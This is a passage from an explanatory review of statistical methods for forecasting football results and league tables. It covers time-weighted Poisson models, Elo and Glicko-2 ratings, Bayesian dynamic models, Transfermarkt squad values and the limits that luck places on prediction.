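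The method works mainly because most of the points are already known. Jurman also simulated 10,000 teams that took 0, 1 or 3 points at random in each round, and the line predicted their totals just as well, with an average error of 4.35 points. A forecaster can do better than the line by assuming that a team will keep earning points at its current rate per match. With the Bundesliga variances, this forecast should miss by about 3.9 points, and shrinking the rate towards the league average first should reduce the error to about 3.6.

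Some of Jurman's other figures look wrong. Jurman reports an average error of 14.24 points for predicting final totals by scaling up the points won so far in proportion to the number of matches. That is about what a team wins in the 10 remaining matches, so Jurman seems to have assumed that teams would win no more points. Jurman also reports that, with 10 rounds left, the line identified all of the top six teams in every one of 425 league seasons. This is hardly possible for a method that misplaces each team by almost two positions on average.

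In a master's thesis, *From Opening Day to Season's End*, Herrlich (2026) measured how prediction accuracy changes as a season goes on. Herrlich trained four types of model on the first 7, 14, 21 and 28 match days of a season (slightly more in two longer leagues) and tested them on later matches. The data came from the top two divisions of Germany, England and Spain in 2019/20 and 2023/24. Accuracy mostly rose with more match days, with the largest gain between 7 and 14 and little change at the end. The best model in each league predicted 72% to 78% of matches correctly.

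No forecast made before kick-off is nearly that accurate. Betting markets' predictions were right in about 55% of the Serie A matches that Pitcan studied. Herrlich's models did much better because their inputs included the goals scored in the first half of the match they were predicting and which team was leading at half-time. The inputs also included betting odds, which already reflect last season, transfers and injuries.

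The improvement over the season is therefore weak evidence of when a team's strength becomes clear. A model trained on seven match days has only about 60 matches from which to estimate how much weight to give a half-time lead or short odds. More matches improve that estimate, but matches from earlier seasons could do the same. Testing how quickly forecasters learn about the teams themselves requires a model trained on past seasons, with only the current results changing from week to week, as in Heuer and Rubner's regression.

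## Models that update strength after every match

Heuer and Rubner's regression gives last season and this season separate weights. Many forecasters instead treat a team's matches as one long sequence. Some give each match less weight as it gets older, and others keep a running estimate of the team's strength and update it after every result.

### Goals weighted by age

The standard example is the model that Dixon and Coles (1997), in *Modelling association football scores and inefficiencies in the football betting market*, fitted to English league and cup matches from 1992 to 1995. Each team has an attack rating α and a defence rating δ. If team h is at home to team a, the home team's expected goals λ and the visitors' expected goals μ are given by

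log λ = γ + α_h − δ_a

log μ = α_a − δ_h

where log is the natural logarithm and γ is home advantage. Because of the logarithm, the ratings multiply. A team whose attack rating is 0.2 above average scores e^0.2 times as many goals as an average team, or 22% more, against any opponent.

Match results alone cannot determine the ratings, because adding 1 to every attack and defence rating would change no forecast. Pitcan, who fitted the model to Serie A, makes the attack ratings average zero. The defence ratings then have a different average, because they also account for how many goals the league produces. Pitcan starts a promoted team with no earlier matches at the league average, because starting it at zero for both ratings would give it a better defence than average.

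The probability of a score is the product of two Poisson probabilities, with a correction for low scores. Dixon and Coles multiply the probability of 0–0 by 1 − λμρ, 1–0 by 1 + μρ, 0–1 by 1 + λρ and 1–1 by 1 − ρ. A negative ρ makes the two draws more likely and the two one-goal wins less likely. For two equal teams with 1.43 expected goals each, a ρ of −0.05 adds 0.6 percentage points each to 0–0 and 1–1 and takes 0.6 points each from 1–0 and 0–1. The chance of a draw rises from 25% to about 26%.

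To estimate the ratings, a computer looks for the values that make the real scores as probable as possible, with recent scores counting most. It maximises the weighted log-likelihood

ℓ = Σ e^(−ξt) × log P

where the sum runs over all past matches, t is the age of a match, and P is the probability that the model gives to its actual score. The decay rate ξ sets how fast old matches fade. A match loses half its weight after a time of 0.693/ξ, its half-life.

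If a team scored three goals 7 days ago, one goal 180 days ago and none 365 days ago, always against average opponents, then with ξ = 0.002 per day the matches have weights of 0.99, 0.70 and 0.48. Without the low-score correction, the most probable scoring rate is the weighted average of the goals, (0.99 × 3 + 0.70 × 1 + 0.48 × 0) / 2.17, or 1.69, compared with an unweighted average of 1.33.

A model that reduces the weight of older matches too quickly discards most of the evidence. In an earlier study, Pitcan weighted a team's last five matches by e^−1, e^−2 and so on, which put 64% of the weight on the latest match. Pitcan later calculated that, with these weights, the five matches held only as much information as 2.1 equally weighted ones.

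The method's likelihood assumes that each team had the same ratings in all its past matches. Ridall, Titman and Pettitt point out in *Bayesian state-space models for the modelling and prediction of the results* that this has an odd side effect, because a new result can change the ratings of teams that didn't play in the match. If Arsenal beat Everton today, Everton look weaker in every earlier match too, so the estimate for a third team that beat Everton last winter also falls. The forecaster also has to refit the whole model after each round.

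### Elo ratings

Elo ratings need only the two current ratings and the latest result. The expected score of the home team is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is its rating minus the visitors' rating, plus a bonus for home advantage. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a defeat 0, so E is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. After the match, the home team's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score and K is a constant that the forecaster chooses. The visitors' rating changes by the same amount in the other direction.

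For example, a team rated 1,600 plays at home to a team rated 1,500, home advantage is worth 60 points, and K is 20. Then d is 160 and E is 1 / (1 + 10^−0.4), or 0.715. If the match is drawn, the home team loses 20 × 0.215 = 4.3 points and falls to 1,595.7, while the visitors rise to 1,504.3. A home win would have raised the home team's rating by 5.7 points, and a defeat would have lowered it by 14.3.

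K also determines how long a result affects a team's rating. Between equal teams, a rating that is 10 points too high raises E by 0.0144. With K = 20, the next match lowers that rating by an average of 20 × 0.0144 = 0.29 points, or 2.9% of the error. At that rate, an old result loses half its influence after about 24 matches. With K = 12, this would take about 40 matches, slightly more than a Premier League season.

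In an Elo rating, an old result loses weight only as the team plays more matches, so a result in May counts almost as much as one the following August, even though the squad may have changed in between. The basic version also does not account for the margin of victory, and it uses the same K (the factor that sets how far a rating moves after each match) for a promoted team as for one with twenty years of results.

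### What Glicko-2 adds

Glicko-2, which Mark Glickman developed from Elo's system, adds a rating deviation (RD) and a volatility to each team's rating. The RD measures how uncertain the rating is, and the volatility measures how erratic the team's performances are. Matches reduce the RD, and the volatility raises it again between updates.

An uncertain opponent pulls the expected score towards one half. Glicko-2 multiplies d in the Elo formula by

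g = 1 / √(1 + 3φ²/π²)

where φ is the opponent's RD divided by 173.7. If the opponent's RD is zero, g is 1 and the formula is Elo's. A team rated 100 points higher then has an expected score of 0.64. With an RD of 200 for the opponent, g is 0.84 and the expected score is 0.62.

The team's own RD has a much larger effect, because it takes over the role of K. Leaving volatility aside, a team that beats an equally rated opponent with an RD of 60 gains about 86 points if its own RD is 200 and about 10 points if it is 60. A new result should change the estimate more when the forecaster knows less about the team, which is also why last season's record mattered less as this season's grew.

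*An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation* (2026) describes a version for football that adds home advantage and gives large wins more weight. The system also adjusts each update according to which team dominated the match statistics, so a lucky win raises a rating less than a deserved one. At the start of a season and after transfer windows, it shifts each team's rating and raises the RD and volatility, so the next results move the rating further. It then turns rating gaps into probabilities for a win, draw and defeat with an ordered logit, a formula that places two cut-off points on a scale of team superiority.

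The study used 3,040 Premier League matches from 2008/09 to 2015/16 and kept the last three seasons for testing. The table shows the separate effects of some of the additions. The Brier score is an average squared error, so lower is better.

| Added to standard Glicko-2 | Reported Brier score | RPS |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1654 | 0.2060 |
| Home advantage | 0.1611 | 0.2060 |
| Margin of victory | 0.1642 | 0.2060 |
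| Changes at season breaks | 0.1648 | 0.2059 |
| Recent form | 0.1654 | 0.2060 |
| Best combination | 0.1587 | 0.2041 |

The best combination improved the Brier score by 4.0% but the RPS by only 1.0%. The two scores seem to measure different things. The paper's Brier formula adds up the errors for all three results, which should give about 0.6 for football, but the reported 0.16 fits the squared error of the expected score E. Standard Glicko-2 leaves home advantage out of E, so adding it reduces that error a great deal. It does not improve the RPS, probably because the cut-off points already allow for home advantage. The 1.0% is therefore the better guide to how much the additions improve a match forecast.

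In the simulations of the test seasons from round 19, the correlation between the forecast and real rankings averaged 0.85, and the forecasts identified 11 of the 12 teams that finished in the top four. The root-mean-square error in points was 6.5. If the Bundesliga figures for points apply, luck alone should produce an error of about 5.6 over 19 matches, so better ratings could not have reduced the error much.

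### Yesterday's estimate plus drift

A Bayesian model describes a team's strength with a probability distribution instead of a single number. The distribution before a match is the prior, and the model updates it with the result to get the posterior. A dynamic model then widens the posterior slightly, because the team may have changed, and uses it as the prior for the next match or period.

Ridall and colleagues update each team's attacking strength using two numbers, p and q, which behave like goals and matches. The estimated scoring rate is p/q. Before each round, the model multiplies both numbers by a forgetting factor just below 1, which leaves the estimate unchanged but makes it less certain. After the match, it adds the goals the team scored to p. It also adds a number close to 1 to q, adjusted for the opponent's defence and the venue.

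Suppose p is 30 and q is 20, so the team's rate is 1.5 goals per match. A forgetting factor of 0.988 reduces them to 29.6 and 19.8. If the team then scores three goals, the new rate is 32.6/20.8, or 1.57. For the summer break, Ridall and colleagues use a lower factor, 0.77 in their simplest version, which reduces p and q to 23.1 and 15.4. Three goals in the first match then raise the rate to 1.59.

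In other dynamic models, each team's attack and defence strengths follow a random walk with normally distributed steps, whose standard deviation is s. The larger s is, the more the estimates depend on recent results rather than older ones. Owen's 2011 model uses the same s for every team, for attack and defence, and at all times. That is a strong assumption, because a club that keeps its players and coach should change less than one that replaces both.

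*Bayesian weighted discrete-time dynamic models for association football prediction* (Macrì-Demartino, Egidi and Torelli, a 2025 preprint published in a journal in 2026) gives each team its own s for attack and for defence in every period. The results determine how much weight the model puts on each of two kinds of prior. In one, s is about 0.11, so a team's scoring rate typically changes by about 12%. In the other, s is usually well above 0.3 and often above 0.5, the value at which the typical change is 65%. If a team's new results resemble its old ones, the model favours the small s and relies heavily on past results. If they differ sharply, it favours the large s and relies mainly on the new results.

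Macrì-Demartino and colleagues used data from the Bundesliga, the Premier League and La Liga from 2020/21 to 2024/25. They split each season at the winter break, or in early January in England, giving ten periods. Ratings stay constant within a period, so the model doesn't update them after every match. They forecast the second half of each of the last two seasons from all the earlier matches, using five formulas for goals. They compared their model with Owen's model, with a version that has separate drifts for attack and defence, and with one that allows more drift at the summer and winter breaks.

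In the second half of 2024/25, the new prior's best Brier scores were 0.627 in Germany, 0.576 in England and 0.576 in Spain, compared with 0.630, 0.579 and 0.583 for the version with separate drifts for attack and defence. This time, the scores add up the errors for all three results. The new prior also improved RPS by 0.002, 0.001 and 0.003 respectively. A year earlier, it led in Germany and England but tied in Spain.

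These gains are small, and the comparison favours the new prior because Macrì-Demartino and colleagues chose the best of the five goal formulas after seeing the scores. The full tables are in the 2025 preprint, where all teams still shared the same s. For the second half of 2024/25, the new prior had the lowest Brier score in 10 of 18 combinations of league and goal formula. At least one rival beat it in seven, five of them in the Premier League. Details of the set-up matter more than the choice of prior. In Germany, the best score of the model with separate drifts was 0.662 in the preprint and 0.630 in the published version, for nearly the same matches.

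The new prior follows large changes quickly. Girona finished third in Spain in 2023/24 and 16th a year later, and the preprint's estimate of their attack peaked in the first season and then fell sharply. But a model that reacts quickly to a real decline also reacts quickly to bad luck, so one example does not show that its forecasts are better.

### How fast old matches should fade

Pitcan tested a range of decay rates on six Serie A seasons, from 2013/14 to 2018/19, and found that 0.002 per day, a half-life of 347 days, gave the best forecasts. Pitcan calls this appreciably slower than Dixon and Coles' rate of 0.0065. If that rate were also per day, its half-life would be 107 days.

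Dixon and Coles, however, measured time in half-weeks. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* uses their value, so it divides each match's age in days by 3.5. Their decay rate is 0.0065 / 3.5 = 0.00186 per day, or a half-life of 373 days. Pitcan's rate is slightly faster.

Two other studies of the Premier League found nearly the same value. Ridall and colleagues fitted a single decay rate to a simple Poisson model to compare it with their own model. *Ranking soccer teams on the basis of their current strength* (Ley, Van de Wiele and Van Eetvelde, 2019) compared ten models on 3,300 matches, trying half-lives from 30 days to two years in 30-day steps. The best half-lives ranged from 300 to 480 days, and the most accurate model had a half-life of 390 days.

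| Study | Matches used to choose the rate | Rate per day | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Coles | English league and cup, 1992–1995 | 0.00186 | 373 days |
| Ridall and colleagues | Premier League, 1996/97–2009/10 | 0.00182 | 380 days |
| Ley and colleagues | Premier League, 2008/09–2017/18 | 0.00178 | 390 days |
| Pitcan | Serie A, 2013/14–2018/19 | 0.00200 | 347 days |

A half-life of about a year keeps enough old matches to average out some of the luck, while giving more weight to recent matches, which better reflect the current teams. It does not mean that teams lose half their strength in a year. The best half-life also depends on how often teams play. For national teams, which play far fewer matches than clubs, Ley and colleagues found that it was three years.

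Rue and Salvesen (2000) reported a memory of about 100 days, which looks like a sharp disagreement but measures something else. As Langseth, in *Beating the bookie*, sets out their model, a team's attack rating follows a random walk, and over a time t the variance of its change is

(t/τ) × σ²

where τ is the 100 days. After 100 days, the variance is σ², and after 200 days it is 2σ². The drift depends only on the ratio σ²/τ, so τ alone does not tell us how fast teams change, let alone how quickly old results lose their weight. If σ² were as large as the whole spread of strength in a league, 100 days would mean very rapid change, which the flat correlations within a season rule out. With a smaller σ², the same 100 days could describe a slow drift.

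Langseth simulated bets on the second halves of two Premier League seasons to compare a model with this kind of drift to one with fixed ratings. The drifting model earned more under only one of four simple staking rules in 2011/12, but lost less under all four in 2012/13. This is weak evidence that drift within a season helps, because a few upsets can decide such returns. Most of the profit in the drifting model's best run, which used a riskier rule, came from two home defeats of Liverpool.

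### One decay rate for a season and a summer

A single decay rate treats 84 days without football like any other 84 days. The table compares how much of its weight a match keeps under three assumptions. The first column uses Pitcan's rate, and the second uses the two forgetting factors from the simplest model by Ridall and colleagues. The third follows Heuer and Rubner's view that strength stays constant during a season, which makes last season's 34 matches worth about 11 current ones to a forecaster who has only goal data.

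| Period | Single decay rate | Separate summer factor | Change only in summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to last match of a season | 0.57 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Summer break | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| One August to the next | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

If strength changes only in summer, the single decay rate is wrong in both parts of the year. In May, it gives an August match little more than half the weight of the latest one, although both are equally informative about the team. In autumn, it gives last season too much weight. Ten matches into a Premier League season, last season's matches have a total weight of about 21 and this season's about 9, but by Heuer and Rubner's figures the two should be about equal. A shorter half-life would improve the autumn forecasts but give useful matches even less weight in spring, so the fitted half-life of about a year is a compromise.

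The fit by Ridall and colleagues supports only part of this argument. Their three models multiply the information from past matches by 0.74 to 0.80 over the summer and by 0.985 to 0.988 for each round. The summer break removes as much information as about 22 rounds of football, although it lasts only about 12 weeks. But matches from early in a season also count noticeably less by May.

Forgetting 1.2% of the information per round implies that team strength drifts fairly slowly. After several seasons, the model has the equivalent of about 55 matches on each team, so its estimate of a team's goal difference per match has an error variance of about 2.8/55, or 0.05. Losing 1.2% of the information raises this variance by 0.0006 per round, or 0.02 over a season, which corresponds to a drift with a standard deviation of about 0.15 goals per match. Heuer and Rubner's correlations could easily have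 missed a change of that size, so the two results are compatible. They differ mainly in how much more team strength changes over the summer than during the season.

Treating the season and the summer break separately improves forecasts only slightly. Ridall and colleagues tested their models on the 14 Premier League seasons from 2010/11 to 2023/24. Their best model had an RPS about 0.001 per match lower than Dixon and Coles' model with a single decay rate. Some of that gain may come from other differences, such as a home advantage that fades at its own rate. A plain Poisson model with the same decay did as well as Dixon and Coles' model, so the low-score correction made no measurable difference. Models that used only wins, draws and defeats had an RPS about 0.001 per match higher than either.

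## Squad market values as information before the season

When a club sells its best striker in July, a rating based on past results doesn't fall until the team has played worse without him. The squad's market value, the sum of its players' estimated prices, falls as soon as he leaves. Market values can therefore improve a forecast in August, when most of the year's change in team strengths has just happened and there are no new results yet.

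### How Transfermarkt values a player

Most studies take their values from Transfermarkt, a website that started in Germany in 2001. Registered users discuss players in its forums and propose values. *Beyond crowd judgments* (Müller, Simons and Weinmann, 2017) explains that a few trusted members, whom researchers call judges, decide which proposals to take seriously and set the final value without a formula. Judges can ignore an agent who is trying to raise a client's price, but nobody else can reproduce their decisions. The site usually revises a player's value only every six to twelve months.

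Premier League players' values get far more discussion than those of players in lower English divisions. *Predictive Modeling of Lower-Level English Club Soccer Using Crowd-Sourced Player Valuations*, by Brown, Bu and colleagues, reports more than 900 comments in the main German-language thread on Premier League values and about 400 in the thread for the next three divisions combined. Many players in those three divisions aren't discussed at all, so a single moderator may set their value, mostly from salary and contract length.

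Market values agree with real transfer fees on average, but not closely for individual players. *The Wisdom of Crowds and Transfer Market Values*, by Coates and Parshakov, covers 5,513 transfers between 1996 and 2016, with an average fee of €3.74 million and an average value of €3.49 million. According to its regressions, when a player is valued at €10 million, the fee has a one in two chance of being below €9.9 million, a one in ten chance of being below about €4.9 million, and a one in twenty chance of being above €18.9 million.

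Coates and Parshakov conclude that the site overvalues cheap transfers and undervalues expensive ones. But their regressions compare players with the same value, so they mainly show how widely fees vary around that value. Much of this variation cancels out when a forecaster adds up a squad's values, but errors shared by a group of players do not. For example, Coates and Parshakov found that the site undervalues players who have appeared for their national team, and such players are concentrated at the strongest clubs.

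### Why forecasters use the logarithm

A few clubs have squads worth far more than the rest. In Brown and colleagues' data from the top four English divisions, the average value of a match-day squad is more than eight times the median. Strength does not rise in proportion to value. If it did, the richest clubs would win almost every match by several goals.

Heuer and Rubner found that strength rises with the logarithm of market value instead. Each doubling adds the same amount of strength, whether a squad goes from €50 million to €100 million or from €500 million to €1 billion. The logarithm also removes the effect of inflation, because if every player's price rises by 10%, the difference between two clubs' logarithms stays the same. For the same reason, a bias that inflates all values in one league by the same percentage doesn't affect forecasts within that league.

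### Adding market value to the two-season regression

Heuer and Rubner added the logarithm of each squad's market value at the beginning of the season to their regression, next to last season's and this season's chances for goals. After 17 matches, this reduced the typical error in a team's estimated strength from about 0.19 to 0.17 goals per match, averaged over the ten seasons from 2001/02 to 2010/11.

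Knowing squad market values helps a forecaster about as much as seeing another seven matches of scoring chances, though because the published figures are rounded, the number could be anywhere from five to nine. Last season's chances were also worth about seven matches. Market values improve the forecast of a team's goal difference over the second half of the season only slightly, reducing the typical error from 7.8 goals to about 7.7, because most of that error is luck.

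A squad's market value from August still helps predict results at Christmas, even though 17 new results are available by then. One likely reason is that users judge players on several years of performances, so the value contains information from before last season. It should also reflect the club's finances, which seem to cause the differences in strength that last for decades.

The 2007/08 season shows how the forecasts change. The table gives the forecasts made at halfway for the second half of the season.

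| Team | Forecast without market value | Forecast with market value | Actual goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayern Munich | +21 | +23 | +24 |
| Hertha Berlin | −8 | −5 | 0 |
| Wolfsburg | −5 | −2 | +12 |
| Bochum | −4 | −7 | −4 |
| Dortmund | 0 | +2 | −8 |

Across all 18 teams, the typical error fell from 6.4 goals to 5.8, but almost all of the gain came from Wolfsburg and Hertha. A single season is therefore weak evidence, and the ten-season average is better.

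Market value should help most with promoted teams, because the regression gives them all the same invented record for last season. In 2007/08, however, market value changed the halfway forecasts for the promoted teams, Karlsruhe, Rostock and Duisburg, by only one or two goals. Heuer and Rubner also report that market value improved their forecasts of single matches, more in the first ten match days than over the whole season.

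### Elo ratings and squad values in European competitions

In *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions*, Csurilla and Csató (2026) tested how much market value adds to a rating based on results, using Champions League and Europa League matches from 2020/21 to 2024/25. For each match, they compared the two clubs' Elo ratings on 1 September and the logarithms of their squad values from the previous season. Both measures were available for 1,394 of the 1,503 matches. The clubs without a squad value were mostly weak.

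Elo ratings and squad market values largely agree. The correlation between the difference in teams' Elo ratings and the difference in their log market values was 0.877. With market value as the only predictor, doubling one squad's value relative to the other's corresponded to an advantage of about half a goal per match.

For each season, Csurilla and Csató fitted their models only to earlier seasons and did not update them during the season. They used the 2022/23 forecasts to choose the weights for combining the two measures, which left 600 test matches in 2023/24 and 2024/25. The first row of the table shows the baseline forecast, which was the base rate. The last two columns show the typical error in goal difference and xG difference.

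| Forecast | RPS | Log loss | Goal difference error | xG difference error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past frequencies | 0.2307 | 1.029 | 1.958 | 1.386 |
| Elo only | 0.1973 | 0.932 | 1.710 | 1.183 |
| Squad value only | 0.1953 | 0.928 | 1.710 | 1.186 |
| Both in one model | 0.1954 | 0.926 | 1.698 | 1.173 |
| Average of the two forecasts | 0.1943 | 0.923 | 1.695 | 1.172 |
| Combination with fitted weights | 0.1948 | 0.925 | 1.686 | 1.168 |

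Elo and squad value predicted almost equally well. The RPS for squad value was 0.0020 lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0078 lower to 0.0039 higher, so the difference is not statistically significant. Elo had the lower RPS in 2023/24, at 0.1829 against 0.1851. The two-season averages imply that squad value had the lower RPS in 2024/25, at about 0.2021 against 0.2068.

A simple average of the two forecasts had the lowest RPS. It beat Elo alone by 0.0030 (interval 0.0001 to 0.0059, which barely excludes zero) and squad value alone by 0.0010, which is well within the error. The average also had the lowest RPS in all seven smaller samples that Csurilla and Csató checked, such as one without matches that went to extra time. Those samples share most of their matches, so they are weaker support than seven separate tests.

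The gain is small because the two measures are highly correlated (*r* = 0.877). The best combination of two equally good measures explains 2/(1 + *r*) times as much variance as either alone, which here is 6.6% more. The test results are close to this. Each measure alone reduced the baseline forecast's squared error in goal difference by 23.7%, and the average of the two forecasts reduced it by 25.1%, a 6% larger reduction.

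This test put market values at a disadvantage because it used the previous season's figures. These left out the summer transfers, which are the main reason to expect market value to help, while the Elo ratings included matches played in August. Squad values still did as well as Elo, which suggests that current values would have done slightly better, but Csurilla and Csató did not test this.

### National teams

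Market values have done better in international football. *Testing the Wisdom of Crowds in the field* (Peeters, 2018) found that they predicted matches between national teams more accurately than either Elo ratings or the official FIFA ranking, and that bets based on them would have made a sizeable profit. Peeters found no sign that users' wishful thinking made the forecasts worse.

The difference from club football probably comes from the number of matches. National teams play few serious matches, so a rating based on results has to include old ones, often played by players who have since retired. Their current players appear for their clubs nearly every week, and Transfermarkt's users take those performances into account when they value players. In club football, the team's own results are already plentiful. Csurilla and Csató suggest the same explanation, but point out that the two studies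 also differ in how far ahead they forecast.

Another reason Peeters chose national teams is that they mix players from popular clubs, whom Transfermarkt users may overrate, with players from unpopular ones. In 2013, more than 70% of users with a favourite club supported one in the top three German divisions (Wang, 2015, *Modelling Association Football (Soccer) Results Using the Wisdom of Crowds*). Values can still be biased by nationality. An earlier version of Peeters' study found that Transfermarkt overvalued Turkish players, perhaps because many of its users in Germany have Turkish roots.

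Wang used nearly the same 1,048 matches from 2008 to 2014 and warned that neither Wang's models nor those in the earlier version were true forecasts, because their coefficients were fitted to the matches they predicted. For a model with about four coefficients, this makes the log loss look better by roughly 4/1,048, or 0.004 per match. That hardly affects a comparison with Elo, because an Elo model fitted in the same way gets the same advantage. Bookmakers set their odds before the match and get no such advantage, so Wang's claim that these models beat the odds deserves some doubt.

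A recent rating system gives market values a smaller role. Silver Bulletin's *How we calculate our PELE ratings* describes the national-team ratings that the American forecaster Nate Silver built for the 2026 World Cup. They work like Elo ratings, but each day they also move slightly towards a level estimated from the players' market values and ages and the country's economy, region and football history. This adjustment changes a team's rating by only about 25 points on average. If two teams are otherwise equal, 25 extra points raise a team's expected score from 0.50 to about 0.54.

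Silver also corrects for players who could join a top European club but stay at home. Many good Mexican players play in the Mexican league, for example, and Japan has a strong league. Market values understate the strength of such countries, so the system raises their expected level.

### Lower divisions in England, Germany and Scotland

Brown and colleagues applied Peeters' method to club football between 2010 and 2024. For each match, they added up the latest pre-match values of each team's starters and available substitutes, and predicted the result from home advantage and the difference between the logarithms of the two totals. They compared this with the Massey method, which rates teams by their goal differences, adjusted for their opponents. They trained the models on the first 80% of each season and predicted the rest.

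The table shows Brier scores, here averaged over the three outcomes instead of added up.

| League | Home advantage only | Massey ratings | Market value | Betting odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premier League | 0.2121 | 0.1912 | 0.1888 | 0.1842 |
| England, second division | 0.2192 | 0.2148 | 0.2145 | 0.2084 |
| England, third division | 0.2167 | 0.2049 | 0.2107 | 0.2010 |
| England, fourth division | 0.2186 | 0.2128 | 0.2172 | 0.2067 |
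| Bundesliga | 0.2135 | 0.1991 | 0.1975 | 0.1930 |
| Germany, second division | 0.2152 | 0.2122 | 0.2089 | 0.2061 |
| Scotland, first division | 0.2170 | 0.2025 | 0.2003 | 0.1963 |
| Scotland, second division | 0.2224 | 0.2141 | 0.2147 | 0.2048 |

Market values predicted results better than the ratings in five of the eight leagues, and the odds predicted them better than both in all eight. This is a hard test for market values, because by the last fifth of a season the ratings already include about 30 results per team in most of these leagues. *The wisdom of crowds and football players* (2016), a thesis on the English, German and Spanish top divisions, also found that market values could compete with Elo ratings.

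Market-value forecasts score better in the Premier League than in the lower English divisions mainly because its teams differ more in strength. When Brown and colleagues left out all matches involving the six richest clubs, the market-value forecast's lead over the home-advantage forecast shrank from 0.0225 to 0.0029, smaller than in the second and third divisions.

Brown and colleagues doubt that the site's accuracy comes from the wisdom of the crowd. If it did, market values should predict best where the most users discuss them, but relative to the odds they did no better in Germany than in Scotland. Brown and colleagues also write that market values failed to beat their simplest ranking model in the German leagues, but by their own scores market values did better (0.1975 against 0.2042 in the Bundesliga). This error doesn't undermine their first argument. Perhaps a moderator who knows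 a player's salary already has most of the useful information, because the club judged the player before agreeing to pay it.

Line-up information seems to add little. Brown and colleagues got no improvement from using only the players who started, and Wang found no significant gain from using a national team's starting eleven instead of its full squad.

### Values that rise after good results

A player's value depends partly on results. Müller and colleagues list playing time, goals and assists among the things that raise it, so a team that wins a lot in the autumn will usually be worth more in the spring. So high value and good results go together partly because the results came first. A club cannot conclude from these regressions that spending enough to double its squad's value would gain it half a goal per match.

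Squad market values partly reflect past results, but a forecaster can still use them as long as they date from before the match. Last season's goals can help predict next season whether they enter the forecast through the league table or through the prices of the players who scored them. A regression that includes both past results and market values also avoids double counting, because the estimated effect of market value covers only what the results do not already explain.

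Market values from after the forecast date can make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose two squads are both worth €100 million in August. One team has a lucky autumn, and by January the site values its squad at €120 million and the other's at €85 million. A researcher who uses the January values to predict the autumn matches will seem to have foreseen the luck. The fitted model will also give market value too much weight, so it will do worse in real forecasts that use August values.

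Part of Brown and colleagues' study may have used market values that already reflected the results it was predicting. They predicted final league tables from earlier seasons' results, then added each squad's average market value for the year, along with weights for recent matches and home advantage. With these additions, agreement with the real Premier League table rose from 0.55 to 0.59 on Kendall's scale. But they do not say when they recorded the values, which could have been averaged over the season being predicted.

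The same problem, in milder form, affects their match forecasts for whole seasons. Market values predicted matches better than the Massey ratings in all four English divisions, but the ratings used only earlier seasons, while the site kept revising its values during the season. By April, the values reflected months of results that the ratings left out.

Csurilla and Csató avoided the problem by using values from the season before, but those values miss the summer transfers. Silver's system uses only the information available on each date. For a preseason forecast, the best choice is probably a value dated just before the first match, which includes most of the summer's transfers and none of the new results.

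## The limit on prediction when team strength is known

Scoring chances, last season's record and market values all help a forecaster estimate each team's true strength more accurately. Even a forecaster who knew that strength exactly could not predict the luck in each match, which Heuer measured for the Bundesliga seasons from 2005/06 to 2016/17.

### A single match

With home advantage removed, a match's goal difference is the gap between the two teams' strengths plus luck. The informative variance in these seasons was 0.34. The gap depends on both teams, so its variance is twice that, or 0.68. The random variance in one match was 2.71, with an error of 0.06. The two add up to 3.39, and the share that comes from strength is

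0.68 / 3.39 = 20%

The other 80% is beyond the reach of anyone who knows only how good the two teams are over the season.

Temporary swings in form account for 0.11 of the 2.71, counting both teams. A forecaster who also knew each team's current form could predict (0.68 + 0.11) / 3.39, or 23%, of the variance. Heuer treats the remaining variance of 2.60 as the prediction limit for an average match.

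The benefit of perfect knowledge looks even smaller when measured in goals. Forecasting the average home advantage for every match gives a typical error of 1.84 goals (√3.39). Knowing both teams' strengths reduces the error to 1.65 goals, and also knowing their form reduces it to 1.61.

An ordinary forecaster can get close to that limit by the end of a season. According to Heuer and colleagues, estimating a team's strength from the goals in 33 matches leaves an error variance of about 0.06. For two teams the variance is 0.12, which adds only about 0.04 goals to the typical error in predicting one match. They also suspect that reporters who say a team played unusually well or badly are mostly reacting to the final score.

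Luck has such a large influence mainly because goals are rare. Fischer and Heuer point out that this influence would disappear if matches lasted much longer and the teams kept up their level. In a match *k* times as long, the expected gap would be *k* times as large, so its variance would grow by a factor of *k*², while the variance of luck would grow only by a factor of *k*. Using Heuer's variances, the two would be equal at *k* = 2.71 / 0.68, or about 4, so a match would have to last about six hours for strength to matter as much as luck.

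Fischer and Heuer list two other obstacles. Red cards and injuries change a match after the forecast is made, and the effect of a missing player or an unusual tactic is hard to quantify even when forecasters know about the absence or tactic beforehand.

The total number of goals in a match is harder to predict than the goal difference. Fischer and Heuer's best model for the total had a log loss of 1.883 over all possible totals, compared with 1.895 for a forecast that was the same for every match. For goal difference, the figures were 1.901 and 2.08. The total is hard to predict because teams hardly differ in how many goals their matches contain. Heuer and colleagues put its informative variance at 0.035, compared with 0.22 for goal difference, so even perfect knowledge of the teams would explain only about 2% of the variance in total goals.

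Teams differ more in attack than in defence. Heuer found an informative variance of 0.155 for goals scored and 0.07 for goals conceded. These add up to 0.225, and the rest of the 0.34 arises because teams with good attacks tend to have good defences too.

### Checking the limit against the Poisson model

In a Poisson model, the variance of luck in the goal difference equals the average number of goals in a match. That average was 2.86 in these seasons, 0.26 above the measured variance of 2.60. The gap is about four times the error of 0.06, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Heuer attributes it to the excess of draws, which pulls goal differences towards zero, and estimates that this lowers the variance by 0.25. The corrected Poisson value is therefore 2.61, very close to the measured one.

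The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correction of 0.25 comes from comparing the model with real goal differences in the same league, so the check is partly circular. The value of 2.86 is an independent check, since it comes from counting goals and requires no estimate of team strength.

It also seems too large for draws alone. When a one-goal win becomes a draw, the squared goal difference falls from 1 to 0, so one extra draw per 100 matches lowers the variance by only 0.01. The excess of draws that Heuer and colleagues found was largest for 0–0, at a little over 20%, and had disappeared by 3–3. Even if every drawn score were 20% more common than predicted, there would be about five extra draws per 100 matches, which would lower the variance by about 0.05.

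Big wins are probably also rarer because the score changes how often each team scores. Shelopugin and Sirotkin estimate that a team one goal ahead scores 20% less than normal, and its opponent 20% more. In a match between equal teams, this would lower the variance by about 0.4, bringing the Poisson value down to about 2.45. That is below the measured 2.60, so the effect would more than explain the gap and leave some variance for differences between matches that a forecaster might learn about before kick-off.

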